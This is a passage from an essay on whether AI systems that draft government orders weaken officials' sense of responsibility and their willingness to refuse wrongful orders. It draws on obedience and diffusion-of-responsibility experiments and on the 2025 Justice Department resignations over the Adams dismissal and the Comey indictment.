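Kentucky's judges apparently acted as if a recommendation would protect them, while the public in Ozer's experiments gave a judge no such protection. Both results could be right, because a judge may worry less about the average voter than about one opponent's advertisement, and "I followed the law" may be a good answer to that. Judges could also be mistaken about the public, but a mistaken belief that they are protected would affect their decisions as much as a correct one. According to *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021), a commentary on mock-juror research, liability is likely to influence whether physicians follow AI advice. But physicians can only act on the liability they expect, and few of them will have read the studies of how jurors judge it.

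Scenario studies also leave out most of what makes Hollis's blame uncertain. The blame she should expect from one signature is *ekB*, where *e* is the probability that the order is wrong, *k* is the probability that someone traces a wrong order to her, and *B* is the blame she would then get. Participants in a scenario already know that there was a mistake and who was involved, so their ratings concern only *B*. Suppose one draft in ten is wrong and someone traces one wrong order in twenty to her. Raising *B* from 50 to 60, about the increase an AI teammate produced in Nyilasy's studies, would raise her expected blame from 0.25 to 0.30. If the agency began rechecking half of all files, *k* would be at least 50% and her expected blame at least 2.5, even with *B* still at 50.

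Few people make this calculation before signing, and one colleague's public disgrace might frighten Hollis more than any audit rate. But the calculation suggests that an AI system could affect expected blame mainly by changing *k*. Recording which pages she opened would make it easy to prove that she never looked at page 31, while producing thousands of similar orders could make hers harder to notice.

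Participants who imagine themselves in a story may also predict their own feelings badly. The students who read a description of Milgram's experiment expected almost nobody to reach 450 volts, but most of the men in the experiment did. A participant who says she would feel 56% responsible for a discriminatory loan has not spent years approving loans and has no manager waiting for the next one. She also knows that the loan was discriminatory, whereas Hollis has to decide while the order still looks correct.

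### Cover for a refusal

Writers on how a machine's advice protects officials from blame mostly worry that this protection will help officials go along with the machine's mistakes. In Kentucky, however, the recommendation was to ask arrested people for less bail money, and judges who followed it used the state's power more sparingly. Officials are protected when they follow the machine's advice, whatever it is, including when it advises a refusal.

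Pruitt's draft could have come with a warning that the tool had not identified the source of the March payment and that Hollis should not sign until someone had. Hollis could then have sent the file back without defending her own judgement to a manager who wanted the queue cleared. A similar warning could matter more in a legal office. If a minister wanted to detain protesters without a court order and the AI-written memo concluded that this was unlawful, an official who refused could cite the memo. Refusing would be easier for her, even though she might be no braver than before and feel no more responsible.

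If the memo instead concluded that the detentions were lawful, refusing would look like one official setting her opinion against the government's own legal analysis, and she could expect more blame than if there had been no memo. A superior who controls the tool can therefore make refusal safer or riskier without speaking to anyone who might refuse.

US immigration authorities may have done something like this when they removed release recommendations from their risk-assessment tool. Officers could still release people, but they could no longer cite the tool's recommendation when they did. Albright cites research by David Hausman which found that release rates fell by 50% after the change. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the lost recommendations may explain only part of the fall.

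## Does a sole approver feel more responsible than a chain of officials?

Suppose that before Hollis's agency bought its AI system, an order like Pruitt's reached her only after an investigator, a drafter and a lawyer had worked on it. If she had doubts, she could tell herself that three colleagues had found nothing wrong. If AI replaces those colleagues, she has nobody to pass the responsibility to and might feel more responsible than she used to, much as Darley and Latané's students acted faster when they thought nobody else was listening.

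To make up for the three people who have gone, Hollis would have to become much more willing to refuse, so Pruitt could still be worse off.

### Mice, money and being pivotal

A person is pivotal when her choice alone settles whether something happens. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) tested whether people behave worse when they probably aren't pivotal. An earlier version with the same title (Falk and Szech, 2017) gives the detailed results.

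They offered 252 people, mostly students, €10 each to let a healthy young mouse die. Everyone first watched a video of gas killing four mice. Of the 124 people who decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, all at the same time, and a single choice to kill was enough to kill all eight of the group's mice. In the groups 58.6% took the money, and every group lost its mice. (A laboratory had bred the mice and would otherwise have killed them all, so the experiment actually saved some. Participants learned this only afterwards.)

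In Falk and Szech's model, a person takes the money when *u* > *pc*, where *u* is what the €10 is worth to her, *p* is how likely she thinks it is that her choice decides the outcome, and *c* is how much the deaths matter to her morally. For someone deciding alone, *p* is 1. In a group of eight, her choice decides the outcome only if all seven others turn the money down. If each of them refused as often as people who decided alone (54%), the chance of that would be 0.54⁷, or about 1%, so by refusing she would give up €10 and almost certainly save nothing.

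People's choices fitted this reasoning. They were 8.4 percentage points less likely to kill for every 10 points higher they rated their chance of being pivotal. Of the 17 people who guessed that nobody else in their group had chosen to kill, only one chose to kill. But about 18% of those who thought they had no chance of being pivotal still turned the money down, perhaps because they wanted no part in the killing.

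A second experiment used a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer instead of mice. People could give up the donation to keep €10 for themselves. In groups of eight, if even one person took the money, all eight donations were cancelled.

| How people decided | Kept the money |
| --- | --- |
| Alone | 39.7% |
| In groups of eight, all at once | 58.3% |
| In groups of eight, one after another | 72.1% |

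Those who went first in a sequence were about as generous as people deciding alone. But once someone had kept the money, almost nobody later in the sequence gave theirs up. When the groups learned the result and chose again, they became even more selfish, by 12.5 points when members chose at the same time and 14.2 points when they took turns, while people deciding alone hardly changed.

In these groups, one willing person was enough to cause the harm. In a chain of officials where everyone must sign, any one of them can prevent it by refusing. An official in such a chain is pivotal if everybody else signs. If she has nine colleagues who would each independently refuse 5% of the time, the probability that she is pivotal is 0.95⁹, or 63%. Hollis signs last, when she knows that the others have signed, so her decision already settled the outcome before the AI system arrived, and removing her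 colleagues can't make her more pivotal.

The experiment is a better model of an office where a rejected file goes to another approver. Each approver can reason that Pruitt will lose his benefit anyway. An agency could remove that excuse by giving each file to one official whose refusal is final, but having AI prepare the files doesn't do this by itself.

### Colleagues who go along

Colleagues might weaken an official's resistance even when she knows that her refusal would work. One of the 21 Milgram conditions combined in *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) tested something like this. Three teachers each proposed a shock level, and the lowest proposal was used. Two of the teachers were actors who always proposed going higher, so the participant could hold the shocks down every time, and nobody ordered him not to. Seven of 40 participants still went to 450 volts, compared with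 one of 40 in a condition where participants set the level alone.

This supports the idea that an official resists better without compliant colleagues. However, participants in both conditions could keep the shocks low without confronting the experimenter. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis of Milgram's conditions in which an average of 11% of participants went to the end when they could stop without directly clashing with the experimenter, compared with 55% when they could not. Hollis may have to confront a manager to refuse, which could make her colleagues' effect larger or smaller.

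### Someone else at the switch

In another variation, the participant only read out the word pairs while an actor gave the shocks. Thirty-seven of 40 people continued to the end. According to Milgram, they excused themselves by saying that the man who pulled the switch was responsible. In the comparable condition where participants gave the shocks themselves, 25 of 40 continued, so refusal was five times as common (37.5% versus 7.5%).

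The indirect role of only reading out the words seems to matter in itself. Participants in that role also had two obedient actors beside them, which might have made them more compliant. But when Milgram had two actors press participants to obey, 29 of 40 did, only slightly more than the usual 25. Haslam and colleagues also found that the indirect role predicted obedience after allowing for the other features they coded. They warn, however, that many participants doubted the set-up and that the experimenter often departed from his script.

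*The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999) describes an unpublished experiment by G. A. Shelton that put participants one step higher in the chain. After reading about Milgram's study and answering questions on it, they played the experimenter and directed a teacher to shock a learner. They knew the learner was acting but not that the teacher was too. The teacher grew anxious, cursed, complained of stomach pains and pleaded to stop, yet 22 of the 24 participants kept giving orders up to 450 volts. They apparently didn't connect their own behaviour with what they had just read.

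In Australia in 1974, Kilham and Mann compared people who passed on orders with people who carried them out. Those who passed them on were more obedient, and Grzyb and Dolinski count this as support for Milgram's agentic state. Among the 50 people who carried out the orders, 28% obeyed to the end (40% of the men and 16% of the women), which Blass calls the lowest rate in the literature for a standard version of the experiment. But these people took their orders from someone they believed was another participant, and they may have refused partly because a fellow volunteer has less authority than a scientist.

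Caspar and colleagues' later study of people relaying orders found a similar gap in felt responsibility between those who chose and those who only passed on a choice. Together, these experiments suggest that the investigator, the drafter and the lawyer were less likely to refuse than Hollis was, since each could say the decision was hers. If so, AI would be replacing the officials whose possible refusal offered the least protection.

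They don't show that Hollis feels more responsible once those officials have gone, because she was always the one at the switch. To test the hypothesis, an experimenter would have to keep the participant at the switch and vary whether people or a machine did the earlier work.

### Does a second checker help?

If a chain of approvers makes each official careless, an agency might lose little by shortening it. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier and colleagues used a flight simulator to test whether professional two-person crews would avoid the errors that single pilots had made. The crews still showed automation bias. Neither training about the bias nor displays prompting crews to verify the automation's output had any effect.

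Two pilots in a cockpit look at the same instruments, so the study mostly concerns a second person who sees what the first one sees. A second approver who read only the AI-written summary of Pruitt's finances would likewise see the same information as the first. The investigator used to open his bank record itself, so losing her could matter much more than losing a second approver.

Many organisations also require two people to approve a decision, as a safeguard against bribery. Jan Schickora tested this "four-eyes rule" in a 2011 laboratory experiment, *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, and found more corruption when two people decided together than when one decided alone. The messages between partners suggested that arguments about profit had displaced concern for others. Hollis gains no money from ending Pruitt's benefit, and two officials who decide separately can't persuade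 each other, so the result applies more to joint decisions than to a second signature.

### Is the AI a colleague too?

The hypothesis assumes that Hollis feels she is the only one reviewing the file. She may not feel this way if she thinks of the AI system as a colleague who has already looked at it.

Caspar and colleagues review evidence that people have a weaker sense of agency when they act alongside another person, perhaps because they also picture what that person might do. This doesn't seem to happen with things that appear to have no intentions, such as an ordinary computer. In their own experiment, people ordered about as many shocks through a robot, a mechanical device that pressed buttons, as through a human, roughly 22.5 out of a possible 60. People's time estimates also gave no sign that their sense of agency differed between the two.

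A system that writes two pages of reasons and cites the regulation seems much more like a colleague than like a device that presses buttons. The cadets in Salatino's drone experiment felt less responsible when a system recommended what to do. But when people imagined being on a two-member team that made a mistake, they took a larger share of the responsibility if their partner was an AI than if it was human. So the system may reduce how responsible Hollis feels, though perhaps by less than three human colleagues did.

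How the agency presents the system could affect how responsible the approver feels. Suppose Hollis's screen lists a "drafter", a "legal reviewer" and a "quality checker", each with a green tick, but all three are copies of one model working from the same summary. Hollis could feel reassured that she was the fourth to approve the order, although the earlier checks weren't independent and nobody had read page 31.

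### How much more often would she have to refuse?

The chance that at least one official in a chain refuses follows the same formula as the chance that at least one bystander helps. If ten officials each independently refuse a wrongful order 5% of the time, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To give the same protection, a sole approver would have to refuse 40% of the time, eight times as often as each of the ten. At the same 5% rate, the chance in Hollis's old office of four was 18.5%, so she would have to refuse 3.7 times as often as before to match it alone.

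Nobody has measured whether removing an official's fellow approvers has an effect that large. In the mouse experiment, 54.0% of people deciding alone turned the money down, compared with 41.4% of people in groups, a ratio of 1.3. If one refusal had been enough to save a group's mice and people had chosen the same way, about 99% of the eight-person groups would have saved them (1 − 0.586⁸), compared with 54% of people deciding alone. People might have chosen differently under that rule, but the example shows how a group can prevent harm more often than one person even when each member is less likely to refuse.

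A sole approver can more easily match a chain's refusal rate if the other officials rarely refused. With Milgram's figures, three officials in indirect roles would each refuse 7.5% of the time, and the official who acts directly would refuse 37.5% of the time. The chance that at least one of the four refuses is 1 − 0.925³ × 0.625, or 50.5%. To match that alone, the last official would have to refuse 50.5% of the time instead of 37.5%, which is about a third more often.

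Officials in the same office are also unlikely to decide independently, since they share a manager, a training course and perhaps an AI summary. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that in some fraction of cases all ten officials sign or all ten refuse, and that in the rest they decide independently.

| Share of cases in which the ten act as one | Chance of at least one refusal | How many times as often a sole approver must refuse |
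| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 40.1% | 8.0 |
| 50% | 22.6% | 4.5 |
| 90% | 8.5% | 1.7 |
| 100% | 5.0% | 1.0 |

A long chain of people who think alike gives Pruitt little more protection than one person does. If the agency had already let its drafters and lawyers copy one another's conclusions, replacing them with AI would take away less of his protection than the number of lost jobs suggests.

The calculation changes again if the director can replace anyone who refuses. Suppose he can do this once for each post, and the replacement is as likely to refuse as the original official. Both people must then refuse for the order to be blocked at that post. The probability of that is 0.05², or 0.25%, at each of the ten posts, so the chain stops only about 2.5% of wrongful orders. A sole approver who could be replaced in the same way would match this by refusing about 16% of the time, three times as often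 as one of the ten. Replacement therefore weakens a chain of mildly reluctant officials more than it weakens one determined approver.

A director who wanted the order signed would probably replace an official who refused with someone he expected to sign. Under either arrangement, each refusal would then delay him but not stop him. Officials who knew that refusing would only delay the order might also stop refusing, for the same reason people in the mouse experiment took the money.

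### What colleagues add besides another refusal

The calculation includes only refusals, but a colleague who signs can still help stop an order. The investigator might ask in an attached note where the March payment came from. Hollis would then not have to notice the problem herself, which was the step where she was most likely to fail. The lawyer might write a memo about his doubts and leave the decision to her. If each of ten officials independently had a 20% chance of recording a doubt about a wrongful order, the chance of at least one warning in the file would be 89%, even if hardly any of them would refuse to sign.

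Open dissent can also change what other people do. In one of Milgram's variations, two actors playing teachers refused to go on, and the experimenter urged the participant to continue without them. Thirty-six of 40 participants refused, compared with 15 of 40 in the ordinary version. Haslam and colleagues found that peer pressure to disobey had a strong effect and pressure to obey had only a marginal effect. If officials respond in the same way, a chain with one or two open dissenters could be far safer than one would predict from its members' individual refusal rates. It could also be harder to defeat by replacing the officials who refuse, because their replacements would know that somebody had refused before them.

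Disagreement among superiors has a similar effect. When two experimenters of equal rank gave Milgram's participants opposite instructions, nobody gave another shock after they disagreed. A legal office that contradicts the director could give Hollis the same reason to stop, but only as long as someone who works there is willing to do so.

Haslam and Perry (2014) point out that Milgram's participants were alone in a laboratory and couldn't find allies, as people under pressure often can elsewhere. Hollis has fewer potential allies once her colleagues are gone. She can't ask the drafter over lunch whether the order looks odd to him too, or agree with the lawyer to both send it back.

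Colleagues are also witnesses. If the director had told the old office to count back payments as income, several people would have known, and any of them could later have told an auditor, a court or a journalist. With an AI system, he only needs to have the vendor change a setting. The system's logs might record the change, but someone would have to keep them and know to ask for them. Hollis could be conscientious and still have nothing to report, because nobody gave her the instruction.

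## Does feeling responsible lead to refusal?

The worry about AI preparation depends on officials refusing wrongful orders because they would feel responsible for carrying them out. If they mostly refuse for other reasons, Hollis could feel little responsibility for Pruitt's order and still send it back, and an agency could make her feel more responsible without getting more refusals.

### What people said after obeying or refusing

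Milgram's results seem to support the assumption, since participants who had refused took more of the responsibility for the learner's suffering than those who had obeyed. But they answered after the session, when those who had defied the scientist had good reason to think that what happened was up to them, and those who had given the highest shock had good reason to want the scientist to be responsible. A person's general attitude to authority could also affect both the behaviour and the rating. Any of these effects could produce the same ratings even if nobody had refused because they felt responsible.

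Some participants may not have thought about responsibility until Milgram's staff asked. Milgram describes an obedient man who didn't seem to understand the question. When the interviewer put it more simply, the man blamed the experimenter, saying that he himself had been paid and had to follow orders.

People's remarks during a session are better evidence. Jarrett (2011), in *Rethinking Milgram's obedience studies*, describes how Jerry Burger and his colleagues analysed participants' remarks in a replication that stopped at 150 volts. Participants who said they were responsible for their actions were the least likely to be willing to go further. Those who voiced concern for the learner needed more prompting but were just as likely to continue. So sympathy for Pruitt might make Hollis hesitate without stopping her.

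However, Burger's team also counted remarks from the debriefing, and someone who says "I'm responsible for this" may already have decided to stop. A stronger test would change how responsible people feel before they decide, for example by telling a randomly chosen half of the participants that the experimenter will be held responsible for any harm.

### Experiments designed to produce refusals

Emilie Caspar led many of the experiments on orders and the sense of agency. Of about 800 people she had tested, only 27 had disobeyed, and only 21 of those did so to spare the victim. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021), she changed the design to get more refusals. The experimenter now gave orders through headphones from another room, and 64 of the 96 orders were to give a shock. The shocks were real but only mildly painful, and participants swapped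 roles halfway through. Of 180 participants, 108 said they had deliberately disobeyed.

Caspar also varied what people had to gain from obeying. Those who earned €0.05 per shock refused 25% of the orders to give one, while those who earned nothing refused 45%. Giving people a reason for the orders, even a mundane one, had a similar effect, cutting refusals from 43% to 20%. Caspar told them that the study was a control for another one and would measure muscle activity when they pressed buttons.

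That result may matter more for AI preparation than anything about responsibility. Pruitt's order comes with two pages of reasons, and a drafting system can produce reasons for almost any order, including one that a human drafter would have struggled to justify or declined to write. This would make a difference mainly for orders that have no good justification, since human drafters already gave reasons for ordinary ones.

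People who felt more responsible refused more often (correlation 0.30), and differences in felt responsibility were associated with about 9% of the variation in refusals. Feeling bad about the shocks had the same correlation with refusal. Among those who had disobeyed, people who gave more weight to moral reasons refused more often, and this correlation was stronger (0.55). Caspar collected these answers afterwards, so they have the same problem as Milgram's.

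Three later studies used versions of the same task. Caspar, Gishoma and Magalhaes de Saldanha da Gama (2022), in *On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context*, tested 144 Rwandans born after the 1994 genocide, half of them in Rwanda and half in Belgium. Tricoche, Rovai and Caspar (2024), in *When the brain says “No!”*, scanned people's brains while they decided. Le and Caspar (2026), in *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, tested 70 people of various nationalities.

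| Participants | Orders to give a shock that they refused | Felt responsibility | Intentional binding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students in Belgium, 2021 | 7–61%, depending on the set-up | Higher in people who refused more | Not measured |
| Young Rwandans, 2022 | 4% in Rwanda, 36% in Belgium | Higher in people who refused more | No link with refusal |
| Civilians in a scanner, 2024 | Over 90% for a quarter of the people, under 10% for many others | No link with refusal | No link with refusal |
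| Mixed nationalities, 2026 | 22% of all orders, including orders not to give a shock | Slightly higher in people who refused more | Stronger when refusing than when giving a shock on orders |

The Rwandan result is the hardest to reconcile with the assumption that feeling responsible leads to refusal. Participants in Belgium refused about ten times as often as those in Rwanda, yet the two groups felt about equally responsible. Felt responsibility might help explain why one person in a group refuses more than another, but it can't explain the gap between the groups. Deference to authority may explain part of that gap. The group in Rwanda showed more of the brain activity that Caspar and her colleagues associate with attending to the experimenter's orders, and people with more of this activity refused less.

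The 2024 study may have found no link because of its instructions. In pilot sessions nobody refused, and participants later said they hadn't dared to disobey in a hospital. So Tricoche and colleagues told everyone that they did not have to follow the orders and that "ultimately it is your decision". Nearly everyone then refused at least once. The instructions may have made most people feel responsible, leaving few differences for the researchers to detect. If so, an agency might get more refusals by telling Hollis clearly that she may refuse than by trying to change how she feels. But in the 2022 study, telling people they were free to decide made no clear difference.

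### Agency, empathy and guilt

The evidence linking the sense of agency to refusal is weaker. The 2022 study had usable time estimates from fewer than half of its participants. Le and Caspar did find stronger binding when people refused an order to give a shock (they underestimated the delay by 108 milliseconds) than when they obeyed one (77 milliseconds). But when people obeyed an order not to give a shock, they underestimated the delay by 100 milliseconds, which did not differ significantly from refusing. Binding therefore seems to have depended on whether people hurt someone rather than on whether they disobeyed.

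People can also refuse without a strong sense of agency. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues, 2025) compared 53 Belgian officer cadets with the civilians from the 2024 study. The cadets refused less often than the civilians and had a weaker sense of agency when they did refuse. An approver might similarly feel that the rules required her to refuse.

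Responses to other people's pain predict refusal somewhat better. In the 2022 study, people whose brains responded more strongly to seeing a shock refused more often. In the 2024 study, people refused more often if brain regions associated with empathy and guilt were more active after they gave a shock on orders. Those regions have many other functions, though, and people's own ratings of the victim's pain didn't predict refusal in that study.

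Ghent University's *The brains of genocide perpetrators and rescuers analysed when asked to obey* (2026) describes a study in which an experimenter ordered people who had lived through a genocide, as adults or children, to take money from someone. Rescuers, who had saved lives during the genocide, responded more strongly to that person's sadness than bystanders and former perpetrators did, and a stronger response was associated with more refusals. Former perpetrators felt less responsible and obeyed more. They also tended to minimise their part in the genocide, so their low ratings of responsibility might reflect a habit of excusing themselves that they acquired long after it.

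If empathy does cause refusals, it is less likely to make Hollis refuse, because all of these participants could see the person they were harming and she can't. The same would have been true before AI.

### How much would a loss of felt responsibility cost?

If the link that Le and Caspar found between responsibility and refusal is entirely causal, each point lost on a 100-point responsibility scale would reduce refusals by about 0.27 percentage points, based on their correlation (0.28) and the spread of their participants' answers. In Salatino's drone experiment, an AI recommendation lowered cadets' responsibility ratings by 25 points on a 200-point scale, equivalent to 12.5 points on a 100-point scale. A drop of that size would reduce refusals by about 3.4 percentage points, from 22.4% to 19% of all orders. If two-thirds of the orders were orders to give a shock, as in Caspar's 2021 experiment,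 the refusal rate for shock orders would fall by about 5 percentage points.

That effect is small compared with the 23-point fall in refusals when Caspar gave people a dull reason to obey. The true effect could be larger, because a single rating at the end of a session is a crude measure of what someone felt during it, which weakens the correlation. It could also be zero, because Le and Caspar's correlation was no longer significant after they corrected for testing many factors at once, though responsibility was just significant in a model that included several of those factors.

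All these participants also knew exactly what they were being asked to do. An experimenter's instruction to give a shock is explicit, whereas Hollis may never find the back payment. The estimate covers only the cases in which she finds it.

### Other reasons to refuse

Refusals that look the same can have different motives. Seyll, Sezibera and colleagues (2026), in *Neural processing of obedience and resistance among former genocide perpetrators and rescuers*, asked the Rwandan participants why they had refused. Many said the money belonged to someone else. But one bystander who refused every time was suspicious: "You can accept the money while it was a trick." Others had learned that easy money leads to trouble. These participants were protecting themselves as well as, or instead of, the person who would have lost the money. Fear of being judged by others in the room was not associated with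 refusal in any of the groups, though nobody there could have prosecuted or dismissed the participants.

Some people refuse because they object to the order itself. When Milgram's experimenter told one participant that he had no choice, the man replied, "If this were Russia maybe, but not in America," according to Scientific American. His reply was about what kind of country he lived in, not about his responsibility for the learner.

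Research on real officials adds motives that a laboratory can't reproduce. O'Leary (2017), in *The New Guerrilla Government*, uses "guerrilla government" to mean public servants working against their superiors' wishes. For her book *The Ethics of Dissent*, she examined three main cases and 21 shorter ones of career officials who resisted, usually covertly, according to a review by Boyer. She stresses professional identity, saying in the University of Kansas' *How public organizations can manage dissent to avoid possible leaks, 'guerrilla government'* (2017) that the more you tell professionals they can't do something, "the more likely people are to say 'watch me.'"

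O'Leary chose cases in which officials resisted, so we can't tell from them how many equally proud professionals went along. Professional identity can also favour obedience, as it perhaps did for the officer cadets. Covert resistance may not look like refusal either. If Hollis signed Pruitt's order and then phoned him to say that he should appeal, or leaked the director's setting to a journalist, an auditor counting signatures would record her as obedient.

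Loyalty to an institution can also lead officials either to refuse or to approve. *Should I Stay or Should I Go* (2021), based on interviews with conflicted US civil servants, describes people with distinguished records and no earlier political activity. Their backgrounds make it less likely that they objected for partisan reasons, and fit the idea that they objected because they cared about their service. But an official who cares about her agency may sign a bad order to spare it a scandal.

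Some of the clearest experimental evidence on refusal concerns support from peers. When two other teachers refused, most of Milgram's participants did as well. In Caspar's 2021 experiment, participants who started as the victim later treated their partner much as their partner had treated them, with a correlation of 0.51, well above the correlation for felt responsibility. They may have acted out of gratitude or revenge more than solidarity, but the result suggests that what others have just done can matter more than a person's own sense of responsibility.

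An official also has to be able to afford to refuse. Many of Milgram's participants saw offering to return their payment as an honourable way to withdraw. Hollis can't hand back her salary and go home. If five cents a shock can reduce refusals by 20 points, having a mortgage to pay could presumably reduce them further. An official with savings or another job to go to might refuse an order that an equally troubled colleague would sign.

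### Which motives could AI preparation weaken?

Using AI to prepare government actions probably threatens support from peers most directly, because it removes the colleagues who might have objected first. It may also make officials feel less responsible, but by the estimate above, this would reduce refusals less than one might fear.

An AI tool's effect on officials' professional identity could change over time. An official who spent years working out claimants' incomes may resent a tool that reduces her job to approving drafts, and look for its mistakes. By O'Leary's reasoning, the agency would be provoking the people most able to find those mistakes. An official who joined after the tool was introduced has no such craft to defend. An agency could therefore see plenty of resistance in the first few years, conclude that its approvers were a reliable check, and lose that check as the experienced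 officials retired.

Moral conviction seems less likely to weaken when AI writes the draft. If Hollis knows the order would take money from someone entitled to it, she has the same reason to think it wrong, whoever drafted it. The AI draft doesn't affect her savings either, and the tool affects her chances of finding other work only if it makes her skills less valuable to other employers.

Fear of prosecution may be the motive for refusal that diffusion of responsibility weakens least, since an approver can feel it without feeling that the act is hers. She could regard a detention order as entirely the system's work and still refuse it because a later government might prosecute her for signing. A reassuring legal memo or a superior's promise of protection could weaken that fear. But fear of prosecution mainly helps against flagrant orders. Nobody would prosecute Hollis for missing page 31,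 so Pruitt has to rely on Hollis's conscience and professional pride.

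## Does having to sign prompt refusal?

An agency could try to strengthen conscience and professional pride by making Hollis sign Pruitt's order by hand instead of clicking "approve". A signature would put her name on the order, so she couldn't later say the office had decided. It would also mark a moment of decision, because the order has no effect until she signs. The law might also make her personally liable for the order, which would give her a reason to refuse even if she felt nothing for Pruitt.

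A click can do most of what a signature does if the software records who clicked and the law treats the click as a signature. The wording above the signature may matter more. A certification is a signed statement in which a named official vouches for the facts or legality of an act. If Pruitt's order included the words "I have checked the source of every payment counted as income", Hollis, who could otherwise skip the check without lying, would have to open page 31 or knowingly sign something false.

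### The Adams dismissal

Some of the best-documented recent refusals to sign took place at the US Justice Department in February 2025. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan had charged New York's mayor, Eric Adams, with bribery and other crimes. On 10 February Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, ordered their acting head, Danielle Sassoon, to seek dismissal of the case while keeping the option to refile it. He argued that the case was making it harder for Adams to help enforce immigration law and that the conduct of Sassoon's predecessor had tainted the prosecution. He also wrote that the department had not assessed the strength of the evidence. Prosecutors need a judge's permission to drop an indictment, so a government lawyer had to sign a motion giving Bove's reasons to the court.

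In *Resignation Letter of Danielle Sassoon*, Sassoon (2025) told the attorney general, Pam Bondi, that she was confident Adams had committed the crimes and could not argue for dismissal in good faith. She cited the oath she had taken three weeks earlier and her duty of candour, the professional rule against misleading a court. She asked for a meeting and offered to resign if Bondi would not reconsider. A lawyer who breaks the duty of candour can lose her licence, so Sassoon had both a selfish and a moral reason to refuse, though she emphasised the moral one in her letter.

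Over the next two days, Bove looked for someone else:

| Officials | What Bove wanted from them | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Danielle Sassoon | To file the motion | Refused and resigned |
| Kevin Driscoll and John Keller, who oversaw the public integrity section in Washington | To have the section take over the dismissal | Resigned |
| Three more prosecutors from the section | To provide a career lawyer who would file it | Argued with him on a video call, then resigned |
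| The section's remaining lawyers | To choose a signer among themselves within an hour | Edward Sullivan volunteered |
| Hagan Scotten, a prosecutor in Sassoon's office | Nothing, since Sassoon never passed the order on to him | Resigned anyway |

A U.S. Senate (2025) complaint about Bove counted eight prosecutors who had resigned by late February.

Some prosecutors refused although nobody had asked them to sign. Scotten, in *Resignation Letter from Assistant United States Attorney*, wrote that he had never had the chance to refuse. He predicted that Bove would find "enough of a fool, or enough of a coward" to file the motion, "But it was never going to be me." Ryan Crosswell, a trial lawyer in the public integrity section who also resigned, wrote that five supervisors had left "rather than convey that order". Milgram's participants hardly ever refused when somebody else gave the shocks,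 but these supervisors gave up their jobs over an equally indirect role. Perhaps their profession had taught them that passing on such an order was wrong in itself, and they could also see colleagues refusing.

Bove still needed a signature to carry out his decision, so he had to approach people one after another, and each had to comply or openly refuse. It took him four days to get the motion filed, and by then the objections were public.

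It isn't clear that Bove needed a career prosecutor's signature. ABC News' *DOJ files motion to dismiss charges in Mayor Eric Adams' case* described Sullivan's signature as required. But Bove (2025), in *Letter from Acting Deputy Attorney General Emil Bove III*, quoted an official note that the attorney general can also file such a motion. Crosswell, in *My Resignation Letter*, thought Bove wanted the section's lawyers to sign "to add legitimacy". An AI system could have written the motion in minutes, but only a career prosecutor's signature could have put that prosecutor's reputation behind it.

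### Why did somebody sign?

According to Crosswell, Bove suggested that whoever signed would get a leadership position, and made clear there would be consequences if nobody did. The lawyers then met without Bove. Scannell, Perez and colleagues report in *‘It was never going to be me’* that the lawyers considered resigning together, but most came to favour picking one person to end the stand-off. Sullivan volunteered to take the pressure off his colleagues, according to two sources in Reuters' *US prosecutor agrees to seek dismissal of NYC mayor’s charges* (2025). One person briefed on the meeting called it "a coercion" rather than a capitulation.

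If that account is right, Sullivan signed partly because he felt responsible for other people's jobs. Making an official feel more responsible doesn't help if she feels responsible for her colleagues rather than for the stranger who is harmed. Hollis might sign Pruitt's order for the same reason if her director threatened to punish her whole team for its backlog.

Bove and Antoinette Bacon, a supervisor in the criminal division, signed the motion along with Sullivan, according to Michigan Public's *Fallout from Eric Adams case continues at the Justice Department* (2025). The motion, as quoted by the blog emptywheel (2025), reads "the Acting Deputy Attorney General concluded that dismissal is necessary". That wording let Sullivan and Bacon sign without claiming the reasoning as their own. Bove appeared alone to defend the motion at a hearing five days later, as Bower (2025) describes in *A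 Lone Bove in Federal Court*.

Requiring one signature from a group is a weak safeguard, because the order fails only if everyone refuses. If *n* officials could sign and each would independently refuse with probability *r*, the chance that nobody signs is *r*ⁿ. Twenty lawyers who would each refuse nine times out of ten would block the motion only about 12% of the time. The department would have had practically no chance of getting all twenty signatures if it had needed them. Resigning in protest also removes the people most likely to refuse next time.

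Despite the refusals, Judge Dale Ho dismissed the case in April 2025. He did so permanently, so the department could no longer threaten Adams with new charges. "Everything here smacks of a bargain," he wrote, according to AP (2025). Sassoon had warned that keeping the charges available would be an implicit threat to prosecute Adams if his cooperation disappointed the department. Ho might have reached the same conclusion without her letter, but the refusals made it much harder to present the dismissal as routine.

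Bove disagreed, telling Sassoon that she had lost sight of her oath by claiming discretion to interpret the Constitution against the policies of an elected president. Elections would matter less if officials refused every order they disliked, but Sassoon did not claim a right to stop the dismissal. She said that she could not request it herself, and Bove remained free to file the motion under his own name.

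### The Comey indictment

In September 2025 the department again wanted to bring a case that its experienced prosecutors would not support, and this time it found one person willing to do it alone. President Trump had publicly demanded action against James Comey, the FBI director he had fired in 2017. Erik Siebert, the interim US attorney handling the investigation in Virginia, concluded that the evidence was too weak. Trump forced him out, according to the ABA Journal's *Judge tosses cases against Comey and James, rules prosecutor appointment unlawful*. Siebert's replacement, Lindsey Halligan, had been one of Trump's personal lawyers and had never worked as a prosecutor.

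Halligan brought the case to a grand jury three days after taking office and five days before the legal deadline for charging Comey. Career prosecutors had reportedly written her a memo explaining why they would not charge him. She alone signed the indictment, as Reason's *A Rookie Procedural Mistake by James Comey's Prosecutor Could Doom the Case* (2025) recounts.

The grand jury approved two of Halligan's three proposed charges. She then signed a second version that left out the rejected charge. The full grand jury never saw this version, and the magistrate judge received both. When the judge asked about the discrepancy, Halligan said she had reviewed only one of the documents and had not seen the other. The judge told her that she had signed it. She may only have been flustered, but if her answer was accurate, she had signed a criminal charge without reading it. She had only two documents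 to keep track of, far fewer than the forty files Hollis has each day.

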